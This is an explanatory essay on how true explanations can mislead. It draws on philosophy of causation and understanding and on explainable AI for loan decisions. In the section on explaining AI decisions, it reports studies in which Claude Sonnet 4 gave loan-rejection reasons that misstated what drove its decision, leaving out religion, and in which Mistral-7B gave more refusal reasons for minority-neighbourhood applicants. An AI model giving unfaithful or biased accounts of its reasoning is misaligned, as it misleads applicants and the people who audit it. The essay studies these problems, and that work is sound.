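# True but misleading explanations: why accuracy is not enough for understanding

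## What an explanation says and what it is supposed to give

An explanation answers a why-question, most often by naming a cause, as in "the pipe burst because the water in it froze." People ask for explanations to understand something and, very often, to decide what to do next. A true explanation can fail to help them do either. Philosophers have studied this problem in their theories of causation and understanding, and psychologists have studied how people choose causes and what they infer from them. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain automated systems' decisions, have encountered the same problem in loan refusals and job screening.

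Here, an explanation is true if it has the form "E because C" and C is one of the causes of E. It is misleading if it is true but leads a hearer who reasons in an ordinary way to form a false belief or make a worse choice than they would have made without it.

In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) describe a case they admit is rather silly. Fire spreads through an apartment building and leaves several units uninhabitable. The fire chief tells the landlord, who also developed the building, that the fire spread mainly because of flammable building material that broke safety regulations. The tenants want to know why the fire spread so fast. The landlord replies that it would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls instead.

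The reply is true. In the story, removing the furniture and adding the fountains would have stopped the fire, and a tenant could even act on that advice in the next apartment. To explain what is wrong with the reply, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh distinguish the core of what an event depends on from the periphery. The moon's pull has some influence on a ripe apple's fall, but the fall depends almost entirely on the weakened stem and the Earth's gravity, so someone who cited the moon would have missed the point. The comparison is a little loose, though, because the apple would still fall without the moon, whereas the furniture and fountain changes would have saved the building. Causal weight alone therefore can't account for the complaint. The rest of it concerns responsibility. An answer that mentions the regulations shows who broke them, and may open the way to legal protection and damage claims.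 The fountain answer gives the tenants no basis for a claim and implies that the fault was theirs.

A defender of the landlord could still argue that the tenants have gained a little understanding, since they now grasp that dry, cluttered walls feed a fire. On what epistemologists call minimal accounts, any correct answer to a why-question brings some small degree of understanding. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh grant this but reply that understanding gained this easily is close to trivial, and that people who ask why want the core. They also concede that nobody has settled where the core ends.

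### Testing for a cause

The landlord's reply passes the but-for test for causation, which says that C caused E if E would not have happened without C. David Hume stated the idea in 1748, and David Lewis built the best-known modern theory on it in 1973, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts. Lewis later counted absences as causes, so a gardener's failure to water the plants can cause their death, and a missing fountain can be a cause too.

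The but-for test runs into trouble when two causes are each enough to produce the effect, which philosophers call overdetermination. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, describe Alice, who comes back from sunny Rome with a tan. She would be pale but for the trip, so the trip caused the tan. Now suppose she also went to a tanning salon, and either the salon or the Roman sun would have tanned her without the other. Neither passes the test, so the tan seems to have no cause. (Lewis thought such symmetrical cases too unclear to count against a theory.) Passing the but-for test is a good sign that something is a cause, but something that fails it may still be one.

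A structural causal model makes all this easier to keep straight. It is a set of equations that say how each variable depends on others. Variables whose values come from outside the model are exogenous; those that the equations determine are endogenous. The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let M be 1 if someone lights the match, and let F be 1 if the forest burns. Given dry wood and enough oxygen, the equation for the fire is

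F = max(L, M)

so that F is 1 as soon as either L or M is 1. An intervention sets a variable from outside the system: cross out that variable's equation, write in the chosen value, and leave every other equation alone. If someone could stop the lightning, L would become 0 and the fire's equation would shrink to F = M. The dependence runs one way only. Firefighters who force F to 0 do nothing to the lightning.

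The but-for test now becomes arithmetic. Suppose lightning struck and nobody lit a match. Setting L to 0 makes F equal to max(0, 0), which is 0, so the lightning was a but-for cause. If both happened, setting L to 0 leaves F at max(0, 1), which is still 1, and the test fails as it did for the tan. Halpern and Pearl repair the test by running it under a contingency. If M is held at 0, contrary to fact, F changes with L, so the lightning counts as a cause. They have to limit which contingencies are allowed. Suppose fire A burns down a house just before fire B would have reached it. If A had never started, the house's fate would have depended on B, but B did not burn it down. Their rule, roughly, is that a contingency must not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome.

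The apartment fire has a different equation. Let B be 1 if the builder used the illegal material, T be 1 if the tenants' walls are dry and lined with belongings, and S be 1 if the fire spreads. In the story, changing either B or T to 0 would have stopped the fire from spreading, so S = min(B, T), which is 1 only when both B and T are 1. The fire chief's answer and the landlord's answer therefore have equal standing in the equation, which does not show that one of them involves a crime.

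In Halpern and Pearl's framework, only endogenous variables can be causes, and the modeller decides which variables are endogenous. Modellers usually treat oxygen as background, though someone studying fires on Mount Everest might well make it endogenous. A landlord who treated the building material as background would end up with S = T, and could validly derive that the tenants' belongings were the only cause. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a virtue, since it shifts the dispute to which model represents the situation better. That is reasonable when two experts disagree, but a tenant who hears one sentence from the landlord never sees the model.

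On a widely held view, which Harding and colleagues adopt from the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, an explanation should do more than name a true cause. It should also let people answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed had some factor been different. The apartment model has two factors with two values each, which makes four cases. The tenants saw the first case themselves when the illegal building with dry walls burned. They learn about a second case, the same building with wet walls, from the landlord's reply. The reply leaves out both cases in which the building is lawful, including the one they need, the lawful building with ordinary furniture. Deciding which what-if questions matter most is a further problem, and a hard one for any event with as many causes as a car crash.

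### Explaining a decision by an AI system

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh built the fire case as a warning about automated lending. In their parallel example, an AI system refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. It would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. Age weighed most in the decision, and a lower age was the smallest change that would have led to approval. If the bank mentions only the debt and the income, its explanation is true but misleading, like the landlord's.

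Both statements are counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the inputs that would have altered the system's decision. Two other kinds are common. A feature attribution gives each input a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. For text, these numbers are often drawn as a heat map over the words. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that someone fits to imitate the complex one and then offers as an explanation of it.

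Researchers in this field call an explanation's truth its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They doubt that any explanation can be completely faithful, because an explanation approximates the system, so it loses information and will differ from the system on some inputs. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) supports a version of that doubt with a theorem. If a system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable to people and completely faithful to its behaviour. A usable standard therefore has to be modest, and an explanation counts as faithful if it correctly describes something about how the system produced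 its output. The debt explanation meets that standard.

Even an explanation's accuracy is difficult to check, because researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly. They rely on indirect tests, and the results can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

By contrast, an explanation for a refusal can be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates how the system decides. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed in a single respect. In one pair the difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other, and its written reasoning cited religion in neither case. In the rejection it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, while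 in the approval it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The reason it gave for the rejection was false, not merely selective like the landlord's. The ratio probably did count for something, but it was not insurmountable, since the model approved the other application with the same ratio.

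Reasons can be biased even when decisions look even-handed. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, showed each of 8,373 real mortgage applications to four small open models twice, changing only the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share. One model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate. But among applications it refused both times, it gave significantly more reasons for refusing the version from the minority neighbourhood in 12 of 15 comparisons. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions, so they cannot explain the extra reasons.

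### Two ways for a true explanation to fail

A true explanation can leave its hearer without understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from the philosopher Bradford Skow, in which someone can know that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid without having any idea why acid would do that. This person believes nothing false but can't explain the color change any further.

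A true explanation can also mislead. The tenant concludes that the bookshelves were to blame and never consults a lawyer. The 65-year-old concludes that age had nothing to do with the refusal, and spends years paying down debt when there may have been grounds to contest the decision. Both have learned something real, and the applicant can now answer a what-if question about the bank's system. So a hearer can gain some understanding and still be misled, while the hearer in the litmus case gains none but is not misled. The remedies also differ. More detail about the mechanism might help in the litmus case, but more detail about how furniture burns would mislead the tenant further.

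How satisfied people feel is not a reliable sign of either failure. An accurate explanation may leave them unsatisfied, and a conspiracy theory can give them a strong sense of understanding. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) identifies a similar problem in AI explanations. What goes wrong there depends on how well the user understands the model's reasoning, and making the explanation more convincing does not fix it.

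These two faults differ from lying, intending to deceive, and making a wrong decision. The landlord is not lying, because lying means saying what one believes to be false. The landlord may well intend to deceive, but an explanation can mislead without that intention. For example, software that searches only for changes an applicant could feasibly make will leave out age. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can make a wrong prediction and still give a faithful account of the reasoning behind it. Similarly, an applicant who should have got the loan may receive an accurate report of why the system rejected them.

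Unfaithful explanations misdescribe how a system reached its answers, but they can still help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the explanations that highlight words and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve decisions.

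American lending rules require accurate reasons for a refusal but little further explanation. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says in its commentary on credit refusals that the lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union required somewhat more in an Austrian case, where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court asked for a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A lender can meet the American standard by truthfully naming the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the cause and saying nothing else. Whether the applicant then understands why the lender refused depends on what understanding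 adds to knowing a cause, and philosophers disagree about that.

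## Knowing the cause without understanding why

On the traditional view, understanding why something happened is just knowing its cause. Someone who knows what made the coffee spill understands why it spilled. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm traces this view back to Aristotle and finds versions of it in Peter Lipton, David Lewis, Jaegwon Kim and James Woodward. Lipton said that going from knowing that something happened to understanding why takes only more knowledge, about causes, and not some "superknowledge". If this view is right, a lender who truthfully names the debt-to-income ratio as the cause of its decision has given the applicant everything needed to understand it.

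Defenders of the view still have to say what knowing a cause consists in, because a person can hold all the relevant facts and miss the connection between them. Grimm imagines a father who knows that his son has come out in hives and is struggling to breathe, and who also knows that the boy has just eaten peanuts, but who doesn't realise that the peanuts caused the reaction. He seems to lack one more fact, the one that joins the others. That thought leads to the propositional model, on which knowing the cause of p means knowing a proposition of the form "p because q". Combined with the traditional view, it gives a definition:

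A person understands why p if and only if, for some q, the person knows that p because q.

Lewis and Kim both held this view. If the definition is right, anyone who trusts a reliable speaker can come to understand something from a single sentence, a consequence that critics later used against it. For example, a father can learn from a doctor that his son is ill because he ate peanuts as easily as he can learn the time of a train.

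### Two cases against the traditional view

In a case that the epistemologist Duncan Pritchard devised and Grimm retells, a family comes home to find that its house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that the cause was faulty wiring. The boy believes him. He can see the ruins, and a reliable source has told him the cause in language he can follow, so he seems to know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. By the definition, he understands why it burned down. Pritchard denied this because the boy has no idea how faulty wiring might start a fire.

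The philosopher Alison Hills offers a moral case of the same shape. Suppose that eating meat is wrong, and that it is wrong because of what animals suffer under modern farming methods. Someone learns both things from a reliable authority and believes them. Then a friend asks about fish, or about animals that farmers raise in better conditions, and the person draws a blank. Hills concludes that this person knows why eating meat is wrong without understanding why. (Suffering is a reason for the wrongness here and does not cause it in the way a spark causes a fire. Grimm deals with this by widening the traditional view from causes to dependence of any kind. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, though his death did not push her into widowhood.)

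Hills later spelled out what the person is missing, under the name of cognitive control. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, reproduces her conditions. Someone who understands why p, where q is the reason, believes that p and that q is why p, and in the right circumstances can

- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in their own words;
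- conclude from q that p, or that p is probable;
- conclude from a similar fact q* that a similar p* holds, or probably holds;
- give q as the explanation when told that p;
- give q* as the explanation when told that p*.

A person who has only the authority's word can do some of this. They can produce q when someone mentions p by recalling the sentence, and they need little more than ordinary English to follow the explanation. They have trouble with q*, the similar reason. If farmed fish also suffer, that supports a similar verdict, and a person with cognitive control would see this or be able to say why fish are different. So the conditions about similar cases do the most to distinguish understanding from having the authority's word. They also matter for decisions, since the tenant's next apartment and the applicant's next loan will be similar to the last but not identical.

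### Whether the boy knows the cause at all

Defenders of the traditional view can reply that the boy lacks understanding because he also lacks knowledge. Grimm suspects that the boy may be able to repeat the chief's sentence without taking in what it says, or may believe only that whatever the chief just said is true. Grimm suggests that to believe one thing happened because of another, a person must at least see that a change in the cause would have led to a change in the effect, and anyone who sees that has begun to understand.

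Paulina Sliwa makes the point more vividly in a passage quoted in Lawler's *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*. Suppose the boy has no idea what faulty wiring is. For all he knows, a house that burned down because of faulty wiring was struck by lightning, was set alight by someone, or burst into flames by itself. He then knows that something the grown-ups call "faulty wiring" caused the fire, but he does not know that faulty wiring caused it.

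That seems right about a boy who understands so little, and Pritchard responded in 2014 with a better case. Kate, a scientist, is watching a chemical reaction, and an expert colleague tells her that the introduction of oxygen caused it. Kate is generally proficient in chemistry, so she knows what oxygen is and has some idea of how it might set off a reaction. She clearly believes her colleague, but if someone asked her why oxygen had this effect on these substances, she would have to refer them to the colleague. Pritchard gives up the case of a medieval alchemist who hears the same sentence, since the alchemist might not even believe it. He also says that his argument never relied on a person with no conception of how cause and effect might be related, which is hard to reconcile with his original description of the boy. Still, the revised case supports his argument, because Kate's grasp of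 the words is no longer in question.

Lawler adds two variations that make the gap harder to explain away. In one, the scientist learns through reliable experiments, rather than from someone else, that oxygen was the decisive factor, but she can only guess how it worked, as is common partway through a piece of research. In the other, Suzy knows that faulty wiring can start a fire in several ways and that faulty wiring somewhere in the house burned it down, but she believes the fire began in the living room when it actually began in the kitchen. She still seems to know the cause despite this mistake. If someone can know a cause while holding a false belief about how it worked, then knowing the cause can hardly consist in knowing how it worked.

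### Two accounts of grasp

Philosophers call what Kate lacks "grasp", but they disagree about what it is. On the counterfactual account, grasping a cause means seeing how the effect would have changed if the cause had been different. On the explanation account, it means having a sound explanation of how the cause produced the effect.

Grimm defends a version of the counterfactual account as a better reading of the traditional view. He says that understanding is knowledge of causes, but not knowledge of a proposition, and he illustrates this with arithmetic. Someone who reads off a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows a necessary truth. If a mathematician then tells them that the sum is necessarily 293, they know that too, but they still haven't seen that the sum could not have been otherwise, and hearing more true sentences won't make them see it. Similarly, the boy can only accept the chief's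 sentence, or he can also see how the fire depended on the wiring, so that with sound wires, other things being equal, the house would still be standing. According to Grimm, a person who sees this grasps the relation itself and will typically be able to answer what-if questions about it.

Grimm deliberately sets a low standard for understanding why something happens. When he chops onions and his eyes water, he thinks he understands why, because he knows the onions are responsible, not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds that chopping releases understands more, since she can predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect, and that an onion bred without them would not. But Grimm considers this a difference of degree. If understanding required the chemistry, he asks, why wouldn't it require the physics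 underneath the chemistry, until almost nobody understood anything?

Pritchard accepts that understanding comes in degrees but denies that the cook has any. Suppose the cook claims to understand why his eyes are watering but can only point at the onion when someone asks for more. Pritchard thinks his audience would feel misled, because people who claim to understand an event imply that they can say how cause and effect are connected. This intuition seems sound in a laboratory but weaker in a kitchen, where "it's the onions" may be all anyone wanted to hear, so it isn't strong evidence on its own.

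Lawler makes the explanation account more exact with a question from Bradford Skow, the philosopher behind the litmus example. If Suzy threw a rock because Billy had been ignoring her, we can ask what his ignoring her has to do with her throwing it. An answer describes the facts or principles that connect the cause to the effect, such as a process, a mechanism or a law. The answer can be short. For example, someone who knows that chopping onions releases an irritant gas that stimulates tears has some understanding, though limited, of why their eyes water. This also answers Grimm's worry about physics, because a single correct step between cause and effect is enough for some understanding.

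The equations for the earlier fires help to show how far the two accounts really differ. Lawler gives a fuller version of the house fire, in which the faulty wiring caused sparks, the sparks set fire to the wooden walls, and nobody fought the flames. Let W be 1 if the wiring is faulty, K be 1 if there are sparks, T be 1 if the walls are wooden, N be 1 if nobody fights the flames, and F be 1 if the house burns down. Then

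K = W and F = min(K, T, N)

On the generous reading, the boy has only F = W, with everything else as it actually was. That gives him the right answer about sound wires, but it doesn't tell him what would happen with faulty wires in a brick house, or with a neighbour who has a hose. If he applied F = W to those cases anyway, he would be wrong in three of the eight combinations of W, T and N, the three in which a house with bad wiring survives.

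Someone who learns how a cause worked can therefore answer new what-if questions. Pritchard agrees that anyone with a solid explanatory account will have a conception of how things might have gone otherwise, but he doubts that this conception has to be non-propositional. Kate's colleague could say what would have happened if the oxygen had been under higher pressure or if another gas had diluted it, and each answer looks like one more proposition the colleague knows. Pritchard also finds the parallel with arithmetic strained, since nobody discovers by pure reason that oxygen causes a reaction. He and Grimm still disagree about a person who can say what would have happened without the cause but can't answer any other what-if question. Grimm says this person understands a little, while Pritchard says they don't understand at all.

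Each account has its own problems. Lawler objects to the counterfactual account with a case in which Anne shoots Carl, and Bob would have shot him if she had not. A witness can know that Carl died because Anne shot him, yet it is false that Carl would have lived if she had not fired. Anyone who thinks that knowing the cause requires the simple what-if answer has to deny that the witness knows it. Halpern and Pearl's repair for such cases would help here, because Carl's death depends on Anne again once we hold fixed that Bob does not shoot. But a witness who can reason that way is doing more than the counterfactual account required of the boy. Lawler also mentions the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Many people know that it happened partly because the American housing bubble burst, but even experts may be unable to say how changes in the bubble would have altered the crisis.

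The worry about parrots applies to the explanation account too. Kate's colleague could dictate the whole mechanism to her, and Kate could memorise it without being able to do any more with it than the boy can do with "faulty wiring". If reciting a cause is not enough for understanding, it is hard to see why reciting a mechanism should be. The mechanism seems to matter mostly because a person can use it to answer questions, which is why Hills treats abilities as central to understanding.

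### What anyone who knows a cause can answer

Xingming Hu (2019) tried to show that even bare knowledge of a cause requires some of these abilities. In the argument, which Morita quotes at length, a child believes that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but she can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu concludes that she doesn't know the push made the car move. To know that, she would have to be able to answer a few what-if questions, both about the push and about things that made no difference, such as her humming to herself.

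The general argument has four steps:

1. A person knows a proposition only if they can rule out the relevant alternatives to it.
2. So for any known cause Y of an event X, there is a set of other events such that a person who cannot rule out each of them as the cause of X does not know that Y caused X.
3. If a person can rule out one of these events, they can say that X would still have happened had that event been different in a certain way, other things being equal.
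4. Therefore anyone who knows that Y caused X can answer what-if questions of this sort.

The argument looks valid, and Morita accepts every step, but it covers only questions about things that did not cause X. The answer to each is that X would have happened anyway. For example, the child can say that the car would have moved even if she had given her dog a different name. For the question about the push itself, Hu relies on a separate claim, that to know Y is among the causes of X is to know that X would not have happened without Y, other things being equal. That claim fails for Carl's death and Alice's tan, where a second sufficient cause was present, unless "other things being equal" implicitly excludes that second cause.

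Morita's own objection is that the what-if answers come from a prior, general understanding of what causes are. In one example, there has been a car collision near the station and nobody knows why. Morita can say with confidence that it would still have happened if his cat had not been sitting on his keyboard. He doesn't know the cause, so that answer cannot have come from knowing it. In another example, strange text appears on his screen, and he wonders whether the cat walked across the keyboard or the keyboard is broken. An expert tells him that it is broken. He can now say that the text would have appeared without the cat, but he still has no idea how a broken keyboard typed it. He argues that this answer also draws on his general understanding of causes, which he needed in order to believe the expert at all.

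People who know the same cause can differ in whether they can answer further questions about it. Alice knows from a good chemistry textbook that an ammonia molecule is polar, meaning that one side of it carries a slight negative charge, because it is shaped like a pyramid. Morita asks what would follow if the molecule were a flat triangle with the nitrogen atom in the middle. The pulls of the three bonds would cancel, and the molecule would no longer be polar. Alice might not be able to say this, while Bob, who has read the same page and started with the same background knowledge, works it out. In another of Morita's examples, a student who has learned that the Earth's rotation makes typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise should be able to say whether it does the same to water in a bathtub drain. It doesn't noticeably do so, because the effect is pronounced only on a very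 large scale.

The bathtub example is a less convincing test than the ammonia example. A student who gets the bathtub wrong may be missing a fact about scale, so a defender of the traditional view can say that one more piece of knowledge would correct the mistake. The ammonia example is harder to answer this way because, by stipulation, Alice and Bob know the same things before they read the page. A defender could correctly say that Bob ends up knowing something extra, but he knows it because he could work it out.

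In 2018 Emily Sullivan, who later co-wrote the landlord case, reached a similar conclusion by another route. She argued that knowledge itself involves abilities. A person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would also have got the colour right had it been green. Her example for causes is a fire that started when old 9-volt batteries touched a cardboard box in a homeowner's basement. She thought that someone who can conclude that those batteries caused the fire can also conclude that AA batteries would not have. Morita disagrees, and seems to be right. If the homeowner tells his young daughter what the fire marshal found and she believes him, she knows the cause through her ability to pick a trustworthy source. But that ability doesn't help her work out that AA batteries would not have started the fire, or that a strip of tape across the tops of the 9-volt batteries might have prevented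 it.

### How much knowledge is enough

Sliwa's version of the traditional view avoids some of these problems because it doesn't claim that a little knowledge is enough for understanding. According to Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Sliwa holds that a person understands why p if and only if they have a sufficient amount of knowledge why p. Sliwa can agree that the boy knows something about why his house burned down but deny that he knows enough, and she can say that the fire chief knows more of the same kind of thing. Palmira rejects Sliwa's thesis, holding that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

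The word "sufficient" is vague, and understanding can't depend only on how much someone knows. A person could learn every fact about the fire, each from a different informant, and never put them together. Christoph Kelp therefore adds a condition on structure. For him, full understanding of something is complete knowledge of it in which the person's beliefs rest on one another in the way that the facts explain one another, and lesser degrees of understanding depend on how close a person comes to this. Kareem Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. On his view, understanding involves nothing more exotic than what scientists do when they test rival explanations and drop the ones that fail.

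The two sides have moved close together. Kelp's condition on structure requires much of what Hills calls cognitive control, and Hu does not claim that knowing a cause is enough for sophisticated understanding. Morita concedes that a low level of understanding often amounts to knowing the cause, and that he cannot say which what-if questions mark the boundary. Lawler would follow ordinary usage and say that the boy knows why his house burned down, because denying it sounds odd, but would call his knowledge shallow.

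If Hu is right, everyone who knows a cause has a rudimentary understanding. The loan applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio caused the rejection can say that the bank would have approved her application if the ratio had been low enough, and that the colour of the application folder made no difference. But she can't say how low the ratio had to be, or whether the bank would accept the same ratio on a smaller income. Her understanding is therefore of very little use if she has to choose between clearing a car loan this year and saving for a deposit.

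Rudimentary understanding is sometimes useful. A homeowner who knows only that old 9-volt batteries started the fire can prevent another like it by throwing out every 9-volt battery in the house. But when people can't remove a cause entirely, or would rather keep it, they need to know what about it did the damage. A homeowner who knows how the batteries started the fire can keep them and tape over the terminals.

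### Understanding without knowledge

The traditional view also faces cases that run the other way, in which a person understands without knowing. Jonathan Kvanvig's example, as Grimm adapts it, has a reader in a room full of falsified history books who happens to pull out the only accurate one. The reader learns that the Comanches dominated the southern plains in the eighteenth century because of their superior horsemanship, sees how the pieces fit, and can answer a wide range of questions about it. Most epistemologists would say that the reader doesn't know these things, since the next book along would have produced false beliefs just as convincingly. Kvanvig says that the reader nonetheless understands. (He still requires the beliefs to be true, a condition that some philosophers drop when they discuss simplified scientific theories.)

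Pritchard accepts only part of this. In his version, Kate finds the cause of the reaction herself, with an instrument, and this time she can explain how the oxygen produced it. If the instrument is broken and gives the right reading by a fluke, she neither knows nor understands. Now suppose the instrument works, but could very easily have been broken without her noticing. He says her belief is still too lucky to be knowledge, but she understands why the reaction happened because nothing went wrong in how she reached that belief. He compares her to an archer who hits the target on a calm day when there could easily have been a gale. The shot is still an achievement, but the archer would deserve no credit for the hit if one gust had blown the arrow off course and another had blown it back.

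He takes understanding to be an achievement of this kind, a success due mainly to the person's own ability. That would explain both halves of his case against the traditional view. Kate understands when she uses the lucky instrument because she does the work herself, but not when her expert colleague does it for her.

Grimm responds to the case of the lucky reader by suggesting, though he is unsure, that a person may also be able to know a cause by luck, even if nobody can know an ordinary proposition that way. When he judges whether someone grasps how one thing depends on another, he finds that he attends to whether they have the ability and hardly at all to how they got it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies from 2018 and 2019 of how people judge such cases, and these give only mixed support to the idea that understanding can be lucky. Cases of luck are less of a problem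 for the traditional view than the case of Kate and her colleague. A defender can accommodate luck by relaxing the conditions on where a belief comes from, but Kate still wouldn't know what the oxygen did, however those conditions were changed.

### Whether one person can give another understanding

If hearers have to do the work of understanding themselves, an explanation may not be enough to give it to them. Myles Burnyeat wrote in 1980 that speakers normally pass on knowledge by expressing it, but that this isn't true of understanding. A teacher may explain type 2 diabetes well to a class that still doesn't understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two explanations for this. Linda Zagzebski holds that each person has to grasp the matter first-hand. Hills holds that understanding is an ability, and that abilities are generally hard to pass on. For example, people don't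 learn to ride a bicycle just by being told how.

The argument from first-hand seeing would also rule out getting knowledge from other people, since, as Allan Hazlett has pointed out, nobody can do another person's believing for them either. Hills's argument is better, but it applies more to demanding abilities than to easy ones. Lawler's sentence about onions and irritant gas is also a counterexample to Pritchard. A hearer who takes it on trust can then say what chopping has to do with crying, and following it is no harder than following any other complex sentence. The onion explanation is short, and the hearer can easily connect its familiar parts. In the ammonia case, Alice and Bob read the same sentences in the textbook, but only Bob could use them.

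People are more reluctant to rely on testimony in ethics. Hills (2013) observes in *Moral Testimony* that nobody objects to someone who takes a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. It is also fine to take moral advice and weigh it critically. But it seems wrong to ask the friend whether eating meat is permissible and simply act on the answer. One explanation is that people want to understand moral questions, not just answer them correctly. Another, from Laura Callahan, is that moral understanding involves emotional responses, which, like abilities, are hard to pass on. Either could explain why the person was lost when the conversation turned to fish. Testimony is still useful to that person, who at least knows which fact about farm animals to start thinking from.

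How much a hearer understands from a true explanation therefore depends heavily on what they already know. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone arrives late for a meeting and, when asked why, says "traffic". The colleague who asked understands at once, because anyone who has sat in a traffic jam knows how it makes people late and can work out that leaving earlier would have helped but a faster car would not. The colleague still has to rely on the speaker to have picked the right cause. If the speaker also left home forty minutes late, "traffic" may be true but misleading, like the landlord's answer about the bookshelves.

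## Choosing which true cause to name

The latecomer who blamed the traffic could just as truthfully have blamed the late start. Almost anyone who explains an event has a similar choice among true causes. Lewis's *Causal Explanation* uses a car crash to show how wide the choice can be. The road was icy, a tire was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Together these made the crash inevitable, or at least very likely. If any one of them had been missing, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely.

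Each of those causes has its own causes, which are also causes of the crash. These chains can branch, since whatever in the driver's childhood made him reckless led to both the drinking and the bald tire. They are also continuous. Between the blind corner and the impact, the car swerved and skidded, and the drunk driver made matters worse by braking. Those are only the most obvious stages of the last second. Lewis calls the whole structure the causal history of the crash, and it includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother.

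Suppose one person attributes a car crash to the bald tire, another to the drinking, and a third to the driver's upbringing. Lewis thinks they may all agree about what the causal history contains and disagree only about which part of it matters most for "the purposes of some particular inquiry". One may be looking for the most remarkable part, another for something that somebody could have fixed, or for somebody to blame.

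Lewis's main thesis is that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Because any such information counts, true explanations are very easy to find. An explainer can name one cause, trace a chain of causes, or merely rule something out, as when someone says that a CIA man's presence at a dictator's death was a coincidence. Lewis even defends a standard example of an empty explanation, the doctor's claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. The claim does rule out the possibility that opium does nothing and the merchants who sell it sneak in to give each patient a real sleeping drug.

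On this view, the landlord who blamed the tenants' bookshelves did explain the fire. Lewis says an explanation may still be unsatisfactory because it is incorrect, gives too little information, or is stale news. The landlord's answer was correct and was news to the tenants, so the only fault on Lewis's list that it could have is giving too little information. Whether it gave too little depends on the purposes of the inquiry, which settle which causes matter, and the person who asks may have different purposes from the person who answers.

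After the crash, an injured passenger might ask the garage that serviced the car what went wrong. The garage can truthfully answer that the road was icy and leave out the one cause that could support a claim against it. Listeners have their own preferences, notably for abnormal causes, but they can choose only among the causes they hear about.

Lenders can also choose which true cause to name. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that a lender sets an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend. "Had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved you" may be true of a loan at a high rate. Qualifying for a cheaper loan might require something different, such as less debt, and the applicant may never learn that a cheaper loan was possible. A lender free to choose which loan to explain could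 choose the most profitable one.

### Thirty-six explanations of one refusal

The 65-year-old borrower would have got the loan if five to ten years younger, or with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. A small scoring model with invented numbers shows how many other true answers the bank could give. Let a, d and i be the applicant's points for age, debt and income, and let the bank approve whenever

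a + d + i ≥ 18

The applicant has 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 points, which is 7 short. Each year younger would add a point, as would each $10,000 less debt and each $10,000 more income. Being seven years younger would have been enough, and so would the change in debt and income, since 5 + 2 = 7. But the bank could also truthfully say that it would have approved someone three years younger with $20,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Counting in whole points, there are 36 ways to make up exactly 7 points from three inputs, and each is a true counterfactual explanation. Eight of them do not involve age. With ten inputs, there would be 11,440 ways.

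Sullivan and Kasirzadeh say that a complex model may allow thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, so software that offers the applicant one or two must filter out the rest. Which ones it should keep depends on the purpose of the explanation. The three aims listed in the 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter and colleagues that made the method popular were to show why the system decided as it did, to give grounds for contesting the decision, and to suggest changes that would reverse it. Wachter's team thought one counterfactual might serve all three. For the 65-year-old, though, the age explanation serves only the first two. The debt explanation gives useful advice but omits the factor that weighed most. A filter that keeps only feasible changes would discard every explanation that mentions age and keep the other eight.

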